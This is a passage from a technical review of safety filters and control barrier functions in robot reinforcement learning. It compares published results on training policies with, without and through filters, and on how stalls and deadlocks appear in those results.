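Three of the four policies won less often with the filter, and the first became no safer. In a symmetric version, where both robots race to score, the late filter raised every safe rate and changed win rates by at most 7.4 points. Wu and colleagues attribute the weak results to policies that repeatedly propose unsafe actions in some states, so that the filter keeps intervening. A robot stalled at the filter's boundary would behave this way, but they did not report how often the filter intervened or separate time-outs from other losses.

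Adding a filter after training can also raise the success rate, because runs that would have ended in a crash continue. *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation* (2025) reports this for simulated navigation. All the unfiltered policies still collided at the end of training, but with a CBF filter they had no collisions and reached their targets more often. Some runs apparently got stuck with no obstacle in view, which the paper attributes to the policy's own decisions. This fits the theory, since a filter cannot create a resting point where it is inactive.

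*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) simulated a humanoid robot that had to follow velocity commands without entering protected areas. A walking policy trained without a filter stayed out of these areas in 80.4 percent of 4,096 runs, with a mean return of 2,428. Filtering its velocity commands with a control barrier function (CBF), based on a simplified model of the robot, raised the share of safe runs to 99.7 percent at a CBF gain of 1, and the return fell only to 2,362. The paper's method, which trains the policy through a learned filter, kept 99.95 percent of runs safe with a return of 2,365. The best CBF filter with the same share of safe runs had a return of 2,182. The two methods differ in the type of filter as well as in whether it was used during training, so the difference in return doesn't isolate the benefit of training through a filter.

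This return is also a weak test of whether the robot gets past obstacles. With a gain of 0, the CBF condition forbids any movement towards a protected area, yet the robot kept 86 percent of its unfiltered return.

### The same filter in training and deployment

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of timing more directly on smaller tasks, with three seeds each. In Car-Circle, a simulated car earns reward for driving fast near a circle without crossing the walls. The policy trained through the filter had a return of 19.20 ± 0.71, and every run was safe. When they trained the policy without exposing it to the filter, the return fell to 8.96 ± 5.21 and 1.6 percent of runs were unsafe. This comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect on the policy, because the filter learns from the same data and may also have become worse. But when they froze a finished filter and trained a new policy through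 it, the return was 18.46 ± 1.39, which suggests that adapting to the filter matters.

The lower return does not show what the car did wrong. Stopping, driving slowly and circling too far out would all reduce it, and the published results do not include final states.

In their other small task, a cart with limited acceleration earns more reward the closer it gets to position 2 or −2, but the safe positions end at 1 and −1. The best safe policy therefore stops at the boundary, and a resting point there is the correct outcome. The return was −220.6 with the filter in training and −230.5 without it, while the analytical optimum was −219.4.

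On the same task, Zhang and colleagues trained a policy through a faulty CBF filter, whose model ignored the cart's acceleration limit. With a gain of 3, the policy learned to collect reward in ways the filter should have blocked. Its return of −187 was better than the optimal safe controller's, but it violated the constraint in every run that started from a state where safety was possible.

Oh and colleagues tested their optimality theorem on two simulated car tasks, driving round a circle and reaching a goal among four pillars. They compared filtered training with two unfiltered baselines, CPO and soft actor-critic (SAC). SAC shifts the policy towards actions its critic rates highly. They trained each method with five seeds, for 100,000 steps on the goal task and 150,000 on the circle task.

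Training with the filter that simulates its fallback before accepting an action produced no violations. Training with the filter that relies on a learned safety value produced some, though fewer than either baseline. On the goal task, both filtered policies matched the return of unfiltered SAC, and CPO reached that return only after much longer training. On the circle task, the policy with the simulating filter earned a clearly higher return than the others.

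These results support the claim that filtering need not reduce reward, but they are a weak test for traps. Oh and colleagues note that the shortest path to the goal often avoids the pillars and walls anyway. The reward on that task is proportional to the distance gained, plus a bonus at the goal, so a car that stops behind a pillar keeps the reward it has accumulated and isn't penalized for waiting. A few such runs would barely change the average. Oh and colleagues report returns and violations, but not final positions or time-outs. They also don't include a policy trained without a filter and then given one, so the results can't show how much training with the filter helped.

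In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) compared policies trained with and without a predictive safety filter. A simulated quadrotor had to fly a figure-eight in five seconds, with position limits slightly tighter than the path. The policies learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much the policy changes at each update. Some trained without the filter and received a fixed penalty for each violation. The others trained with the filter correcting their actions, started each episode from a state it could keep safe, and received a penalty proportional to the squared correction. The researchers trained each version with five seeds and tested it from 100 starting states. The return could not exceed 250.

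| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Rate of change of input, with filter (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 ± 17.1 | 222.1 ± 13.7 | 16.4 ± 17.0 |
| No filter, violation penalty 0.1 | 210.3 ± 14.4 | 222.2 ± 10.9 | 4.7 ± 2.9 |
| No filter, violation penalty 1 | 199.1 ± 15.6 | 206.8 ± 14.6 | 3.2 ± 3.0 |
| Filter, correction penalty 0.1 | 212.6 ± 13.8 | 11.2 ± 15.7 | 9.4 ± 2.9 |
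| Filter, correction penalty 1 | 214.1 ± 14.0 | 31.2 ± 44.8 | 7.5 ± 3.3 |
| Filter, correction penalty 10 | 210.7 ± 14.0 | 210.7 ± 50.0 | 3.8 ± 3.0 |
| Filter, correction penalty 100 | 202.4 ± 13.4 | 202.3 ± 19.1 | 3.0 ± 3.1 |

Every policy trained without the filter had a lower return when the filter was added. Training with the filter raised the best filtered return by 7 percent over the plain baseline, but by only 2 percent over the best baseline with a violation penalty. Most of the reduction in chattering seems to come from the penalties, because the smoothest policy trained without the filter was about as smooth as the smoothest trained with it.

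Training through the filter also cut violations from 83 percent of training steps to about 0.2 percent. Each step took about five times as long, although the policies needed fewer steps to reach a good return.

Each policy flew five times on a real Crazyflie quadrotor. The desired path went well outside the permitted area, so the filter had to hold the quadrotor back. The best policy trained through the filter scored 316 out of a maximum return of 375, compared with 312 for the baseline with a violation penalty of 1 and 264 for the plain baseline. The best filter-trained policy also changed its input 39 percent faster than the penalised baseline.

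Only the rate of change of the input is directly relevant to oscillation here. The return combines the rewards from every step, so very different flights can have the same return. The reward at each step is exp(−2d²), where d is the distance in metres from the moving target. A total of 200 could come from a quadrotor that stays 33 centimetres off target throughout, or from one that tracks perfectly for four seconds and spends the last second far away.

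A policy can also learn while its filter is still changing. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) train the policy and the filter together, using a learned model of the plant. The filter keeps the system away from failures and from states where the model is uncertain, and its limits relax as new data improve the model. On a cart-pole and a simulated walker, this cut failures during training by at least two orders of magnitude compared with established methods. An equilibrium could therefore appear at the edge of the region where the model's uncertainty is low, far from any physical hazard, and could move or vanish after the next round of training.

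### A filter removed after training

A filter can be too slow, or need too much information, to run on the robot. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) reports that, for a team of 20 robots, filtering with one joint quadratic program took 16.9 milliseconds, a third of the control period, and required every robot's state and proposed command. A neural policy took 0.6 milliseconds per robot. An alternative is to use the filter only in training, in the hope that the policy learns to act safely without it.

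In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained policies for a simulated robot that moves in the plane among randomly placed obstacles and whose control input is its velocity. They trained policies with a CBF filter, with a reward term that penalises unsafe proposals and large corrections, with both, and with neither. They then tested twelve combinations of training method, run-time filter (on or off) and random disturbances (present or absent) in over 1,000 random environments.

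With the filter on at run time, the policy trained with only the filter succeeded in 98.8 percent of environments, and the policy trained with both safety measures succeeded in 99.0 percent. With the filter off, their success rates fell to 38.7 and 92.7 percent, respectively. The policy trained with neither measure succeeded in 51.4 percent of environments without the filter, more than the filter-only policy did.

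The policy trained only with the reward term reached 91.9 percent, 0.8 points below the policy that also had the filter in training. Chance could explain a gap of that size in a test this small. With random disturbances, the gap widened to 4.1 points, with 87.6 percent for the reward-only policy and 91.7 percent for the other. Yang and colleagues do not report how much the results varied across training seeds, and none of the twelve configurations adds a filter to a policy trained without one.

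They also tested policies trained with both components on a real Unitree G1 humanoid, without a run-time filter. The robot climbed steps 30 centimetres high and walked around obstacles that its velocity command would have driven it into. They reported no success rates for these demonstrations.

The quadrotor policies of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues became just as dependent on the filter. With a correction penalty of 1, removing the filter reduced the return from 214 to 31. A penalty of 10 preserved the average return, but the returns varied much more. All the policies violated the constraints without the filter.

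Part of the reason is the action aliasing that Markgraf and colleagues describe. A dangerous proposal earns the reward of the safe command that replaced it, so the critic may learn to assign it a high value. Gadipudi and colleagues tested this with three robots that had to cross an arena with four obstacles. The robots accelerated in response to commands, sensed only nearby objects, and had no filter during the test. Each row of the table averages three seeds with 100 episodes each.

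| Training | Episodes with a collision (%) | Robots that reached their goal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SAC through the filter | 98.3 | 100.0 |
| Implicit Q-learning through the filter | 8.0 | 99.9 |
| SAC plus distillation | 0.0 | 95.4 |
| Implicit Q-learning plus distillation | 0.0 | 93.4 |
| Distillation only | 0.0 | 93.2 |
| CBF-RL | 44.0 | 11.4 |

The SAC policy learned where to go but not how to avoid collisions. Implicit Q-learning, which rates only the commands that the robots actually executed, had far fewer collisions. This is consistent with aliasing being the problem, but the two algorithms also differ in other ways. A second problem is that the filter keeps near-collisions out of the training data. When Gadipudi and colleagues tested the same two policies with 16 robots, the robots collided in every episode under both policies.

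The proposed remedy, distillation, generates artificial states in which robots are about to collide. In each state, the filter corrects the action of a simple goal-seeking controller, and the policy learns to imitate the corrected action. Distillation eliminated collisions in the three-robot test with both SAC and implicit Q-learning, so aliasing does not make SAC unusable. With 16 robots, collisions still occurred in 13 percent of episodes for SAC and 7 percent for implicit Q-learning. In 17 of 18 flights with teams of three or five real Crazyflie drones, every drone reached its goal without contact.

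Gadipudi and colleagues also prove a safety bound for robots whose command is their velocity. Let ν be the amount by which the policy's command falls short of the barrier condition. If the robots start safe and ν never exceeds ν̄, then

h ≥ −ν̄/α

at every step, provided the gain α times the time step is below one. Errors don't build up over time, because the barrier condition keeps pulling h back. But the bound covers only safety. A robot that never moves meets the barrier condition with ν = 0.

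A policy that closely imitates the filter near an obstacle can reproduce the filter's resting points, so removing the filter does not necessarily remove them. The topological obstruction also applies to any continuous policy that stays safe. In the four-obstacle scenes, the distilled policies missed 5 to 7 percent of their goals, and the filter missed about 5 percent. Gadipudi and colleagues attribute the missed goals to the scenes and report that their policies wait where obstacles leave a narrow gap.

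### Runs that stay safe and never finish

Gadipudi and colleagues count collisions and goals separately, which reveals failures that a safety rate alone would miss. For three robots with velocity commands, local sensing and four obstacles, CBF-RL had collisions in only 4.7 percent of episodes, but none of its robots reached a goal. Putting the filter back hardly helped, so the failure here probably lies in the trained policy. Gadipudi and colleagues blame the reward term, which penalises any approach to an obstacle or another robot, even though every route through a crowded crossing requires such an approach.

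A policy can also avoid its task when no filter is used. In hardware experiments by Wu and colleagues, a defender trained with CPO and run without a filter was safe in all ten trials but won none. It moved passively across the field and did not contest the human attacker.

Zhang and colleagues describe a case where a safe resting point is the intended outcome. When someone pushes their humanoid hard towards a protected area, it may fall away from the area, and falling does not count as unsafe. In simulation, this approach had the highest safe rate, 85.5 percent, but its mean return was 80 ± 105, against about 116 for the CBF filters. The results do not include a count of falls, and a robot lying on the floor can have the same return as one standing in the wrong place.

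*GCBF+* (2024) reports a safety rate for robots that never collide, a reaching rate for those that end at their goals, and a success rate for those that do both. Subtracting the success rate from the safety rate gives the share of robots that stayed safe without reaching their goals. A similar calculation works for *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026), which tests a filter around a SAC policy in 100 fixed scenarios. With the proposed filter, the vehicle had no collisions and reached a goal within 50 seconds in 98 or 99 scenarios, depending on how far ahead the filter planned. The other one or two runs must have timed out. The paper notes that an infeasible reference trajectory can make the vehicle stop.

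*Safe multi-agent motion planning under uncertainty for drones using filtered reinforcement learning* (2023) comes closest to measuring a region of attraction. It reports runs of a learned policy from a 100 by 100 grid of starting conditions. Fewer than 2 percent of the runs failed to reach the target within 80 seconds. The paper labels these "loiter", which covers both standing still and moving without arriving. With several drones, the learned policies and the filter together succeeded in 92 percent of cases. The filter only keeps corrections small and does not coordinate the drones.

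A time limit cannot distinguish a trap from a saddle. A robot can stay near a slow saddle, like the one behind the post with k₂ = 2.9, until time runs out, and the log then records a stall where there is no trap. A longer run would correct that mistake, but the last few seconds of each unfinished run could be more informative. The filter's corrections in those seconds would show whether the filter or the policy had stopped the robot, and repeated motion would reveal an oscillation. Moving the robot slightly away from its final state would show whether that state attracts nearby states. The main results of the training studies include none of these measurements.

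*Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025), which uses a learned barrier function, reports deadlock with every CBF method tested in a long experiment with several TurtleBots, which are small wheeled robots. The robots' goal-seeking commands drove them towards unsafe regions, and the filters held them in place. With the filter still on, a hand-written rule detected pairs of robots with similar headings and commanded them to turn away from each other. The researchers applied this rule for 100 time steps so that the robots would not fall back into deadlock. If the robots did fall back after shorter manoeuvres, the deadlock attracted nearby states and was not just a saddle, but the experiment did not test this.
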